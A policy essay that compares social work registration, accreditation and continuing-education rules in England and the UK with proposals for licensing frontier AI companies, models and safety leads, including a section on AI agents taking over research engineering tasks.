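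The company is also easier to define than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a new method made training compute a worse proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on hard problems when it has more computing power to work through each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to count. When a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, the law must specify which model that computing counts towards.

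Their sample definition covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 has a similar spending test.

A company might try to split itself up to stay under the limit. Three affiliates that each spent $400 million would be exempt unless the law counted their combined $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways of treating commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

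They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below any such limit. If a company could spend $50 million to build a model capable of helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would not cover it. They maintain only that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear with them first.

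The paper does not call for licences. It considers duties ranging from publishing information to the rules for nuclear power stations, which need an operating licence for each site and face continuous inspection, and it endorses none of them in particular. But its reasons for putting duties on the company apply equally to a licence. The company controls the security, the budget and the release date, and it is still there after the engineer responsible for a mistake has moved to a competitor.

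A company licence gives little assurance about the next model, though. A developer could satisfy inspectors in January that its security and management were good, and in June release a system it had tested badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would partly address this by requiring reports at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to increase a system's abilities or risks. The regulator would then know about a release, but couldn't prevent it without a power of approval.

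### Licensing the model

Proposals in 2023 for licensing frontier models distinguished between deployment and development. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met certain safety standards, much as a drug company must complete trials before selling a medicine. A development licence would come earlier, and might require the developer to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a training run. It was meant to deal with models that somebody might steal before release, and with those that a company used internally and never released.

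There are precedents for controlling development. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. Even so, supporters of the 2023 scheme wanted licences only for the highest-risk AI, and thought licensing might be excessive for the systems of the time, which are now several generations old. They also noted that at either stage the government could license the activity or the organisation carrying it out, so a development licence could in practice be a company licence.

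*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. The procedure would apply to any model whose planned training exceeded a high compute threshold. Before training, the developer would give the regulator details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its abilities would progress. The regulator would authorise training only after verifying the safety and security measures.

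While the model trained under monitoring, the developer and regulator would draw up requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a deployment card setting out where and how the developer could lawfully release it, and which precautions had to continue afterwards. Despite its name, the scheme is a form of licensing, because releasing a model without approval would be unlawful.

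*Certified Safe* reports that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Aviation regulators can draw on a long history of crashes and a good understanding of why aircraft fail. They know how much load a wing must bear, and an engineer can bend one until it breaks. Nobody has an equally complete list of the ways a general-purpose model might cause a disaster. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this, and lists writing a full set of requirements and finding reliable experiments for them among the main challenges. Its most urgent recommendations are largely for research on these problems. If a government began certifying models before solving them, the certificates could reassure the public without making anyone much safer.

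It is also hard to say when a model becomes a new one. A developer can train an existing model further or connect it to different tools, so a model is much less stable than a certified aircraft design. Requiring approval for every small change would be unworkable, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, but a looser rule could let an important change through.

The advantage of approving each release is that the regulator must examine the system people will use. A company licence seems better suited to training, where security and competent management matter most, while model approval seems better suited to release. If a government had to start with only one, the company licence would be safer, because the regulator could inspect a developer's security now without waiting for a complete science of model testing.

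### When AI agents do the engineering

Licensing engineers depends on engineers doing the work, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do a good deal of it. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, gives the company's internal figures for research tasks, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

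The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models for users. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained, people still decide what needs doing and give the agents limited pieces of it, so the 46 per cent figure is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. OpenAI also says that humans are still central to AI development. But the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

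An AI agent has no career to lose and no money to pay damages, so suspending or suing it would achieve nothing. Treating it as a tool and holding the licensed engineer responsible for its output is reasonable while she can check the work. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day, and a person who directs that much work can hardly read it all. Holding her responsible for every line would be unreasonable, much as it would be to hold one social worker responsible for all of a council's cases.

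Agents also weaken the engineer's power to refuse. If an engineer at a frontier company declines to run a shortened safety test, her manager may be able to give the job to an agent. Whether the agent objects depends largely on how its developer, usually the same company, trained it. The 79 per cent success rate is a problem here because someone watching a training run is well placed to notice that a model is becoming dangerous. Unless the law required a licensed person to do or supervise the work, an AI company could give a licensed engineer's job to software, just as an English employer can give social work to staff with another title.

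This change would weaken Sharma's seal less than the rest of her proposal, because the person who approves a training run or a release can answer for it whoever wrote the code. A personal licence therefore makes most sense for the few people with that authority, probably alongside a licence for their company. A company is responsible for its work whether employees or agents do it. Compute thresholds for models are more vulnerable, since agents may find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test should be more durable because it can include the cost of agents as well as salaries, although a developer that runs its own models would have to price them honestly.

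## Entry qualifications and higher tiers

England has no national exam for joining the social work register, although most US states set one. Social Work England approves the courses and largely trusts the universities that run them to decide which students are competent. An applicant must have an approved qualification and adequate English, and be fit to practise. Because the university has already done most of the checking, the regulator takes an average of three working days to approve someone who trained in the UK, according to Hudson's review for the Department for Education. Applicants from abroad typically wait 20 working days. Training varies so much between countries that the regulator has pre-approved only a few foreign qualifications.

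### Courses and placements

Students can take an undergraduate or postgraduate degree, an apprenticeship or a fast-track programme, and the same standards apply to every route. Inspectors read the curriculum and policies, then visit to meet staff and students and watch the teaching. They return every six years. Between September 2021 and March 2025 they inspected 257 courses, approved 48 without conditions and 207 with conditions, and withdrew approval from two. They imposed more than 600 conditions, or about three for each course that received any.

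Most courses therefore had something to put right, which suggests the inspections were more than a formality. But the published results show only whether a course meets the standards, so an applicant can't tell an excellent course from a barely adequate one. Course leaders also told Hudson that the standards were vague. One lecturer called them "too broad to have teeth". In June 2026 Social Work England proposed making a more detailed list of knowledge, skills and behaviours compulsory, in time for the next round of inspections in 2027.

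Social Work England's standards also require students to spend at least 200 days learning in practice settings, although up to 30 of these may be skills training. Students need placements in two contrasting settings. At least one must be statutory, meaning the student does work involving legal powers and high-risk decisions. A practice educator, who is a qualified social worker, supervises the student and recommends a pass or a fail.

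Placements are the part of the system closest to the real job, and also the least consistent. Good ones are scarce, and Hudson found that some students qualify without a statutory placement despite the rule requiring one. Some practice educators have taken a full university course in the role, while others have had only limited in-house training, and they often decide largely alone whether to fail a student. Hudson also cited evidence that Black, male and disabled students may be more likely to fail, and wanted universities and employers to moderate these decisions. Several employers told her they would never hire a new social worker who had not done a statutory placement.

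### The first year in work

New social workers in England usually spend their first twelve months on the assessed and supported year in employment, a programme their employer runs. The Department for Education's *Assessed and supported year in employment (ASYE)*, a guidance page for new social workers, recommends the programme but says it is not compulsory. Registration does not legally require it, so graduates whose employers don't offer it are still fully registered. Hudson heard particular concern that the support varied between employers.

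Northern Ireland made its equivalent compulsory. The Northern Ireland Social Care Council registers new social workers on condition that they complete an assessed year of at least 198 working days. It removes the condition only after the employer confirms that they are fit to practise. This arrangement is better for the public because the employer has to judge the new social worker's performance in a real job before the registration becomes unconditional.

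An AI regulator could give new developers a provisional licence, but a company's good first year with small models would be weak evidence of how it would handle a far more capable model.

### Specialist roles and overlapping frameworks

In 2007 the General Social Care Council, then the English regulator, and its UK partners replaced four separate awards for qualified social workers with three levels: specialist, higher specialist and advanced. England no longer has a general system of levels like this.

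Social work has two specialist roles with legal duties. An approved mental health professional organises assessments under the Mental Health Act 1983 and can apply for a person to be detained in hospital. A best interests assessor helps decide whether a hospital or care home may restrict the liberty of someone who lacks the capacity to consent. Both roles require extra training on courses that Social Work England inspects, and are open to some other professions, such as nursing.

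Social workers who complete the training can have it noted on their register entry, which the regulator calls annotation. Annotation is optional, so some people in these roles don't have a note. Social Work England checks that a person has the qualification, but not that a council has approved them to act, and it has no way to remove the note when an approval expires. Hudson found no case where an out-of-date note had caused trouble, but still recommended that social workers should have to report when they take up or leave such a role. In its response, the Department for Education agreed to consider changing the regulations.

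Some people wanted notes for other kinds of expertise, such as practice education. Hudson refused, because the notes are meant to show who may exercise certain legal powers and would lose that purpose if they became a mark of prestige. That seems right, since a patient facing detention has good reason to ask whether the person seeking it is qualified to do so, whereas a parent doesn't need the register to list every course her social worker has taken.

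Outside these two roles, a social worker who wants to advance has too many guides to choose from. The regulator's professional standards set the minimum for everyone. The British Association of Social Workers publishes a voluntary framework of what social workers should be able to do at each career stage, and many universities use it to assess placements. The Department for Education has separate statements for children's social workers, which it intends to replace from 2027 with early career standards and a two-year induction. Social workers for adults have little comparable guidance. Half the councils Hudson visited had also written their own pathways. One senior social worker told her that colleagues were "swamped" by standards, and another was embarrassed to explain them to students.

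Social work has had a statutory register since the early 2000s, but Hudson still had to ask the government for a single map of the standards, showing what each is for and whether it is compulsory. Ministers agreed to produce one. She thought Social Work England might eventually set standards for training after qualification, but not until it had dealt with its disciplinary delays.

### The accreditation scheme for children's social workers

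England's most ambitious attempt at a higher tier was the National Assessment and Accreditation System, a test for qualified children's social workers. The Department for Education (2017) promised to introduce it by 2020 and originally intended every children's social worker to take it. After a consultation, the department made it voluntary and started with two levels, one for practitioners and one for their supervisors (*Confidence in practice*, 2017).

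A candidate's manager first had to endorse her as ready. On the day of the assessment, she answered multiple-choice questions, worked through two scenarios with actors while an assessor watched, discussed her decisions with the assessor, and completed a timed written exercise.

The first five councils began in July 2018 and struggled to find volunteers. Kantar's *National assessment and accreditation system (NAAS)* (2020), the official evaluation, found that councils concentrated on getting enough people through the assessment, and that several endorsed candidates with little or no scrutiny. Many social workers found the preparation more useful than the test, although they might not have prepared without it. The results letters gave too little detail to show them what to improve. In surveys before the assessments, between 22 and 36 per cent of respondents expected the scheme to make them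 better social workers. Only 10 to 20 per cent of staff replied, so these figures are uncertain.

The scheme had accredited just over 1,700 people, about 5 per cent of the workforce, by the time it ended, according to Community Care. *Children*, a written answer to Parliament by the children's minister (Ford, 2020), gives its cost up to March 2020 as £24 million, half of it in grants to councils. That is roughly £14,000 for each person accredited, including set-up costs but excluding spending after March 2020.

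Kantar also estimated that every £1 spent had saved between £2.03 and £2.28, mainly because councils used fewer agency staff and had fewer children in care or on protection plans. The estimate is too weak to justify the scheme because it came from five councils and made no allowance for other reforms under way there. When the department repeated the figure to outsiders without these warnings, the UK Statistics Authority said the department should have made the limitations clearer.

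The department closed the scheme in January 2022, partly because testing people in person was costly and difficult. It promised a replacement later that year, probably online. Hudson's chapter on training after qualification, written four years later, does not describe one.

### Whether the test predicted good practice

The test had another weakness besides low take-up. A test of this kind is worth having only if people who do well in it are also better at the job, and there was little evidence of that from the start.

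The Department for Education's *Report for social work assessment and accreditation system* (2016) describes the trial, in which 954 social workers took an online test and 204 of them also worked through scenarios with actors. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.22 for practitioners and 0.31 for supervisors. Practitioners' online scores therefore accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their scores with the actors. The department concluded that the two parts tested different skills and that it needed both, though one of them may have tested very little that mattered.

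The trial could not settle this because, as the report acknowledges, social work had no agreed benchmark of good practice to compare the scores with. Instead, the department asked employers to rate whether their staff met the standard. The online test had no pass mark, so the analysts assumed that the lowest-scoring 10 per cent had failed. On that assumption, employers' ratings matched the test results in 91 per cent of cases. But an employer who passed everybody would have matched them in about 90 per cent of cases, whatever the test measured.

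The scenarios are more informative, because observers judged each person against a standard. The observers agreed with employers 78 per cent of the time. In 34 of 171 cases, the observer failed somebody whose employer thought they were good enough. The trial did not establish whether the employers were too generous or the scenarios were misleading. Less experienced social workers did better in the online test, while employers tended to give higher ratings to experienced ones. White candidates also outscored other ethnic groups, and older candidates generally did worse. A regulator that used such a test to decide who could work would need to explain these gaps much better than the trial did.

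### What AI safety would need to agree on

A higher tier needs an agreed body of knowledge for examiners to test and an assessment that predicts good practice. Children's social work arguably had such a body of knowledge, but still could not show that its assessment predicted good practice.

AI safety specialists broadly agree on how to protect a data centre from intruders, how to attack a model to find its weaknesses and why companies should report incidents. They do not agree on what evidence would show that a very capable model is safe to release, which is the question a senior safety specialist most needs to answer. Sharma's plan to make engineers study safety at accredited universities has the same difficulty, since a lecturer can teach the open problem but can't mark a student's solution as correct.

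Predicting good practice would be even harder. Catastrophes are too rare for examiners to check whether people with high marks prevent more of them. Employers' ratings would be even less reliable than in social work, because a safety specialist who does her job well may delay a profitable release and annoy the person who rates her.

There would also be too few candidates to test whether exam marks predict later performance. Suppose ten frontier companies each had five people senior enough to take the exam, making 50 candidates. By the usual statistical conventions, researchers need about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between marks and performance. With 50, they could easily miss it, even if they had found a fair way to measure performance.

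### The American exam for software engineers

The American licensing exam for software engineers ended because too few people took it, only 81 in all. A group of engineering societies and the Texas licensing board developed it for NCEES, the national council that sets US engineering exams. Ten state boards wrote letters of support before work began, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The council planned to survey what software engineers do and need to know, and expected to offer the exam in two and a half to three years.

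Nineteen people registered for the April 2018 sitting of the Software Engineering PE exam. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) explains that NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. The council decided to withdraw this one.

Like the accreditation scheme for children's social workers, the exam had official support but was easy to ignore. Its withdrawal is not evidence that the questions were bad. A compulsory exam for frontier safety specialists could not be ignored, but with 50 eligible people in the industry, it would still fall below the council's threshold for review almost every time it was held.

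### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on advanced AI, proposed a very different kind of tier in its undated policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Under the proposal, Britain's AI Security Institute would change from an advisory body into a regulator that issues three licences.

A developer would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold. It would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. A company that built a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator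 would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

A data centre capable of 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, although it would take more than three years to reach the threshold for a training licence. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, can work at that speed, so the rule would cover many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers. This may be deliberate, because somebody could split a large training run between several small sites, but it would create a lot of paperwork for organisations that pose very little danger.

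The brief would also ban some systems outright, including AI that improves or develops other AI. Read literally, this ban would cover OpenAI's agents, which already carry out research tasks for the company every day.

ControlAI's tiers are based on the risk of an activity, whereas a social worker reached the advanced award by becoming more skilled. A company would need a training licence because of the size of its training run, however able its staff were, and a cloud provider's compute licence would not count towards a training licence. Grading activities is the better starting point for AI because the regulator can measure a training run or a data centre before it has any reliable way to measure expertise.

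The approved mental health professional role combines the two approaches. Applying to detain someone is a serious step, so the law specifies the activity and requires extra training for anyone who does it. A licence to train AI models could work in the same way if the company had to name a qualified safety lead, who would decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Someone would have to set the qualifications for that role.

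### An exam for a frontier safety lead

An exam could reasonably cover security, the law on reporting incidents, the design of safety tests and the statistics needed to interpret them. To pass, a safety lead should have to understand that a clean test result doesn't prove a model is safe. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, a company that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

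The children's social work scheme also offers a good format for testing judgement. The examiners could give a candidate ambiguous test results in a scenario set two days before a planned release, with an actor playing a chief executive who wants to go ahead. They would watch whether she asked for the missing evidence and whether she gave in to the chief executive. She would have to take the exam in person, since current AI models could answer most of the factual questions for her.

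Questions about the arithmetic of rare events and the pressure to meet deadlines would last for decades, but questions about models would date very quickly. NCEES generally updates the content of its civil engineering exams every five to seven years, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. It consults a panel of experts, surveys people in the field and has a second committee turn the results into an outline. That pace is sensible for civil engineering. If the council had started work on an AI safety exam in January 2024 and taken as long as it expected to spend on its software exam, the AI exam would have appeared between July 2026 and January 2027. Any question that treated training compute as a complete guide to a model's abilities would have been wrong by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, about two years before anyone took the exam.

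The examiners could rewrite the technical questions every few months. But only a handful of candidates would then take each version, and nobody would collect enough results to find out whether the exam picked the right people.

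## Renewal and training hours in social work

A degree and a placement show what a social worker could do when she qualified, which may have been thirty years ago. Renewal and continuing professional development (CPD) are meant to cover the years since. None of England's three regulators has ever combined two-year renewal with fifteen days of training, although the system is usually described that way.

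A requirement of 15 days of training every two years combines the rules of two regulators. The 15 days come from the first, the General Social Care Council. Its registrants renewed every three years and had to show 90 hours or 15 days of learning in that time, according to a guide that Gillen wrote for Community Care shortly before the council closed. The two years come from its successor, the Health and Care Professions Council, which set no number of hours. CPD UK's *CPD requirements for Social Workers* confirms the two-year renewal period. Combining the rules exaggerates the old requirement, because 15 days every two years is 45 hours a year, whereas the General Social Care Council required 30.

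Social workers registered with Social Work England renew every year and record two pieces of learning of any length. Of the four current regulators, only Northern Ireland's still measures training in hours.

| Regulator | Period | Renewal | Learning required |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Care Council (England) | Until 2012 | Every three years | 90 hours or 15 days |
| Health and Care Professions Council (England) | 2012 to 2019 | Every two years | No set hours; the council audited a sample of records |
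| Social Work England, first rule | 2020 and 2021 rounds | Every year | At least one recorded piece |
| Social Work England, current rule | Since the 2022 round | Every year | At least two recorded pieces, one of them discussed with a peer |
| Northern Ireland Social Care Council | Current | Every three years | 90 hours |
| Social Care Wales, old rule | Until 31 March 2025 | Every three years | 90 hours, logged with the regulator |
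| Social Care Wales, current rule | Since 1 April 2025 | Every three years | No set hours; registrants confirm that their learning is up to date |
| Scottish Social Services Council, old rule | Until June 2024 | Every three years | 90 hours, including 30 on managing risk |
| Scottish Social Services Council, current rule | Since June 2024 | Declaration every year | No set hours; registrants cover core subjects for their role |

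### Why Scotland and Wales stopped counting hours

Scotland's old rule was the most specific of those that set training hours. Social workers had to spend at least 30 of their 90 hours, or five days, working with other professionals to manage risk to vulnerable people, according to earlier guidance from the Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC). In June 2024 the council replaced the three-year renewal with an annual declaration. It also stopped recording hours and days and now focuses on the skills people need at each career stage, according to its *Social Work Week 2025* (2025).

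The current rule still makes some subjects compulsory. SSSC's *Quick guide to continuous professional learning (CPL)* (2026) lists trauma, adult protection and child protection. Social workers keep their own records and do not upload them, according to SSSC's *Continuous professional learning*. Since May 2025 the council has also picked a sample of people each year who may have to get their employer to verify that the learning took place. SSSC's *Verifying your staff’s continuous professional learning (CPL)* (2025) explains the process to employers.

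Wales went further and dropped its 90-hour rule, which had existed in roughly the same form since 2001. A consultation in 2019 found strong support for judging learning by its results, but the pandemic delayed the change. Community Care's *90 hours of CPD requirement dropped for social workers in Wales* (2025) reported that social workers would no longer have to log their learning with the regulator. They must still keep records, discuss them with a manager and confirm at renewal that they are up to date, and the regulator may check a sample. Social Care Wales' *We've changed our CPD requirements to make it simpler* explained that the "quality and impact" of learning matter most. It is too early to judge the result because social workers renew every three years, so some in Wales will not renew under the new rule until early 2028.

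Northern Ireland's rules show that an hours target can mean very little. The Northern Ireland Social Care Council (NISCC) counts conversations, observation, reading, required training, supervision and "life, work and learned experience" towards the 90 hours. A social worker who has ninety minutes of supervision a month would log 54 hours in three years just by doing her normal job. The council audits a random sample every year, which may discourage people from inventing hours, but confirming that she spent 54 hours in supervision does not establish whether she learned anything.

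One advantage of requiring hours is that an employer can't easily claim a social worker doesn't need time to learn when the law demands 90 hours of it. This advantage would be greater if the hours had to be separate from ordinary work.

### Renewing in England from September to November

Registration renewal in England opens on 1 September. Social workers log in to their accounts, update their personal and employment details, and declare that they can still practise safely and effectively. If a social worker declares a problem, the regulator may take longer to process the application and may attach conditions to their registration.

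The social worker then pays the fee, either in full or in two Direct Debit instalments on 1 October and 1 April. According to Social Work England's *What happens after you apply to renew your registration*, she will lose her registration if the October payment fails and she overlooks the reminder emails, however good the rest of her application is.

The last step is the learning record. Suppose she went on a half-day course about financial abuse of older people. She enters the type of activity, the date and a short description, and writes what she learned and how it has helped, or will help, the people she works with. She also needs a second, different piece of learning, perhaps an article she read. She has to discuss at least one of the two with a peer and record what she got from the discussion. Research in Practice's *Social work CPD renewal window open* (2026), a guide for the latest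 round, lists an informal talk with a colleague, a team meeting, supervision with a manager or a breakout room at a conference as acceptable.

A social worker can record her learning at any time of year, and Social Work England recommends doing so at least four times. Everything is due by the end of 30 November, with no extension. Somebody who joined the register after 1 September only has to pay the fee.

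Social Work England starts updating the register on 1 December, which usually takes a few days but can take weeks. A social worker who has completed all three renewal steps may keep working in the meantime, even though her entry still shows an expiry date of 30 November. If she missed any of the steps, her entry changes to "No longer registered – failure to renew". She has no right of appeal and must stop practising until the regulator restores her to the register. Restoration cost £135 in the 2024 round, according to *The annual registration renewal period is now open for social workers* (Social Work England, 2024).

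Restoration took an average of seven working days in 2025 to 2026, according to Hudson's review for the Department for Education. Hudson also met people who had waited months to return, and a director of adult social services who had considered giving up on supporting returners. The average probably includes many people with easy applications who had just missed the deadline.

### An accurate list

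Annual renewal works well to keep the register current. In 2023, 101,052 social workers (97.8 per cent) renewed. The rate was 96.3 per cent in 2022 and 97.6 per cent in 2025, when 107,492 people were eligible.

The regulator removed 2,514 people for failing to renew in 2025, and 541 of them asked to return. Some of those 541 had no doubt lapsed by accident. Nearly 2,000 others did not ask to return, probably because most had retired, changed career or moved away. Without a renewal requirement, the register would still list them. At that rate, almost 10,000 out-of-date names would build up in five years, close to a tenth of the register, and an employer or parent could not tell which they were.

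No oversight body has found a problem with the register's completeness or integrity, according to Hudson. The register is least reliable in early December, when employers want to know whether their staff are still registered but the entries are not yet up to date. Councils check names by hand, and some pause visits to families until they are sure. Social Work England has given them a tool for checking names in batches, and Hudson recommended letting employers see updates immediately.

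The regulator reviewed the annual cycle in 2025, concluded that the profession accepted it, and kept it. In its 2024 survey, however, only 51 per cent of 1,058 respondents agreed that annual renewal kept the register accurate and gave the public and employers confidence. Still, paying a fee and confirming a few details each year is a small burden for a reliable register. Renewal can't show whether a social worker is good at the job, because she makes the declaration of safe practice herself.

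### What the learning records contain

The learning record is supposed to supply that missing evidence. Social Work England at first required social workers to record one piece of learning a year. Community Care reported before the first round that anyone who recorded nothing would have another 21 days to do it, and that the regulator described removal as a last resort. The regulator still removed 256 people in 2020 and 125 in 2021 for missing the extended deadline, according to Community Care's *Social Work England removes 125 practitioners from register* (2021). Social Work England's *New CPD requirements for social workers who want to maintain professional registration* (2022) added the second piece and the peer discussion after a consultation. The regulator ended the extension at the same time.

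After each round from 2020 to 2023, independent assessors read the records of 2.5 per cent of social workers, chosen at random. Community Care's *Social Work England*, a news report from April 2025, described the process under the 2022 rule. An assessor checked whether at least one piece in the record clearly described an effect on the social worker's practice, and whether she had discussed at least one piece with a peer. If either was missing, a second assessor read the record independently. A social worker who failed both readings received the first assessor's feedback and had her record checked again the following year.

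In the 2023 round, 57 of about 2,500 people sampled (2.3 per cent) fell short, according to Community Care's *Social Work England will not review sample of CPD records* (2024). The test was easy, because assessors read a social worker's own account of what she had learned and could not see her work or ask the people she had helped. Someone who wrote well about a course that made no difference to her would have passed.

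The penalties were also odd, because a social worker who recorded nothing lost her registration, while one who recorded something inadequate received advice. Few people had much reason to expect a check, since 2.5 per cent were sampled each year. At that rate, someone who stayed on the register for thirty years would have about a 47 per cent chance that no assessor ever read her record.

Social Work England's own research, presented to its board in March 2025, found that social workers wrote about their learning with "rigour and detail", but most recorded only the required two pieces, usually during the renewal window. The regulator doubted the quality of reflections written months after the event. Some social workers thought the low minimum meant the regulator didn't value their other learning during the year. Moving from hours to pieces had not solved the basic problem, because people mostly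 stop once they reach a required number.

### Two rounds without checks

Social Work England stopped sampling for the 2024 round while it redesigned the system, and did not resume it in 2025. After the 2024 round, assessors reviewed only the 57 people who had fallen short the year before. An automatic check of everyone else's forms tested whether each section had enough words and whether the two pieces were identical.

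The Professional Standards Authority's *Social Work England Performance Review 2024/25*, which covers January to December 2025, found that the regulator failed the standard on making sure registrants remain fit to practise. The authority had let it pass a year earlier, largely because the system was under review and some checks remained, but by the second year it considered those checks "very basic". The other nine regulators the authority oversees all either read a random sample or involve somebody else, such as a line manager. According to Hudson, no regulator had failed this standard in the previous ten years.

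The regulator had read 600 records as part of its redesign, but the authority gave it little credit for this. The old sample would have covered about 5,000 pieces of learning, and the staff who read the 600 records did not judge their quality or give feedback.

In its reply, Social Work England (2026) defended the pause by saying that the sample gave "limited insight" into the quality of learning. Its annual report adds that the pause freed staff to work on a replacement. The regulator was probably right that the sample revealed little. But the authority had a good answer: social workers who used to write their records knowing that an assessor might read them now knew that nobody would. The authority did not measure whether the records had become worse.

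Some anecdotal evidence supports its worry. An anonymous commenter on Community Care's report admitted to having submitted imaginary learning the year before, with a colleague's help, and planned to include a reference to *The Lion King* next time. Hudson found widespread speculation that social workers were using generative AI to write their records, though she saw no direct evidence of it. If they are, they can easily meet a minimum word count. Hudson thought it might have been better to keep sampling while designing something new, and it seems the regulator could have done both on a smaller scale.

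### Whether continuing education changes practice

Hudson concluded that there was "no clear evidence" that the annual requirement improved practice. Of the 3,087 social workers and managers who answered the question in her call for evidence, 57 per cent disagreed that having to record CPD led them to do meaningful development, and 25 per cent agreed. The respondents were self-selected, and those who disliked recording their CPD may still have learned from it. Trials in health care provide better evidence on the education itself.

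The largest body of trials is in *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), a Cochrane review by Forsetlund, O'Brien, Forsén and colleagues. The reviewers searched for all the relevant trials and combined them by a published method, including 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals. The main comparison was between professionals offered a course, lecture or workshop and others offered nothing. Researchers measured what both groups did afterwards, such as whether they followed a clinical guideline.

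Education meetings improved professionals' compliance with the desired practice by about 7 percentage points, for example from 50 cases in 100 to about 57. The effect on patients was smaller, at about 3 percentage points where the researchers could count patients who reached a health goal. The reviewers judged that meetings "probably slightly improve" practice. That benefit may well justify a cheap workshop on a common problem.

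This evidence is a much weaker argument for the English rule. The trials tested particular courses designed to change particular behaviour, whereas a social worker can choose almost any activity and then describe its effect herself. The trials also tested education, not legal compulsion. A doctor who attends a workshop because she wants to prescribe better may get more from it than one who needs the certificate. An earlier version of the review, from 2009, concluded that meetings alone were unlikely to change complex behaviour, and deciding whether a child is safe at home is among the most complex tasks in any profession.

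Feedback on a professional's actual work is closer to what Hudson wanted. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt, Flottorp and colleagues, 2012), another Cochrane review, examined 140 randomised trials of measuring professionals' performance and reporting it back to them. The typical improvement was about 4 percentage points, but results varied greatly. Feedback seemed to work better when it came from a supervisor or colleague, was given more than once, and included a target and a plan. It helped most where performance was poor to begin with.

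The English audit had almost none of these features. Strangers read accounts of the learning, only 2.5 per cent of people took part, and nearly all of them passed. None of this research was about social workers, whose results are harder to measure than prescriptions. But the research suggests that a manager who regularly reads a social worker's assessments and discusses them with her will do more good than a regulator who collects two forms a year.

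### Hudson's three-year cycle

Hudson recommended that social workers continue to pay for renewal and update their details annually, but submit evidence of learning every three years. Somebody outside the regulator, usually the employer, would assess whether the learning had improved their practice, perhaps as part of an appraisal.

Some other professions have longer cycles. Doctors submit this kind of evidence every five years, nurses every three, and most professions under the Health and Care Professions Council every two. Pharmacists and dentists have an annual process more like the one for social workers in England. Hudson also thought the annual rule could be unfair to people on parental leave, most of them probably women, who may have had little chance to learn anything that year.

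The strongest reason for a longer cycle is that employers could then read every record. With about 105,000 social workers on a three-year cycle, employers would assess roughly 35,000 a year, 14 times as many as in the old sample. They could also compare each record with the social worker's cases, which the regulator's assessors could not do.

Employers may not be good judges of whether a social worker has learned enough. Some councils barely checked the candidates they endorsed for the accreditation scheme, and a council short of staff has a reason to approve everyone it employs. Employers may also be why some social workers don't learn enough. In a 2025 survey of how well employers met the sector's own standards, time and opportunity to learn scored lowest among social workers in adult, children's and mental health services alike. A manager who had cancelled a social worker's training to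 cover a vacancy would then have to judge whether that social worker had learned enough. The regulator would still need to check a sample of managers' decisions and find someone to assess social workers who have no regular employer.

An article from BASW, the British Association of Social Workers, called the longer cycle "sensible" but warned that it would work only if social workers saw the learning as part of a professional framework they found useful. Otherwise, the change would only postpone the deadline. The warning is fair, because people who now write up their learning each November could wait until November of the third year.

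In a Community Care reader poll, 609 of 838 voters said England should follow Wales and stop requiring evidence of learning at renewal. The voters chose to take part and would have less paperwork under the change, so the poll is poor evidence about public protection. It does suggest that a more demanding system will need a better explanation than the last one had.

### The 2026 round and the next reform

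Responding to Hudson in July 2026, the Department for Education supported a review of longer cycles and stronger outside assessment. It treated the annual fee, the registration data and the yearly confirmation of fitness to practise as separate questions that needed more legal and practical work. Annual renewal therefore looks likely to continue, even if social workers no longer have to provide evidence of learning every year.

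Social Work England accepted Hudson's recommendation. It planned a formal consultation by December 2026 and a new approach for the 2027/28 renewal year, according to Social Work Today's *Review urges Social Work England to reform CPD and fitness to practise* (2026). The consultation has since been delayed until early 2027. The regulator had already paused the work once to wait for Hudson's findings.

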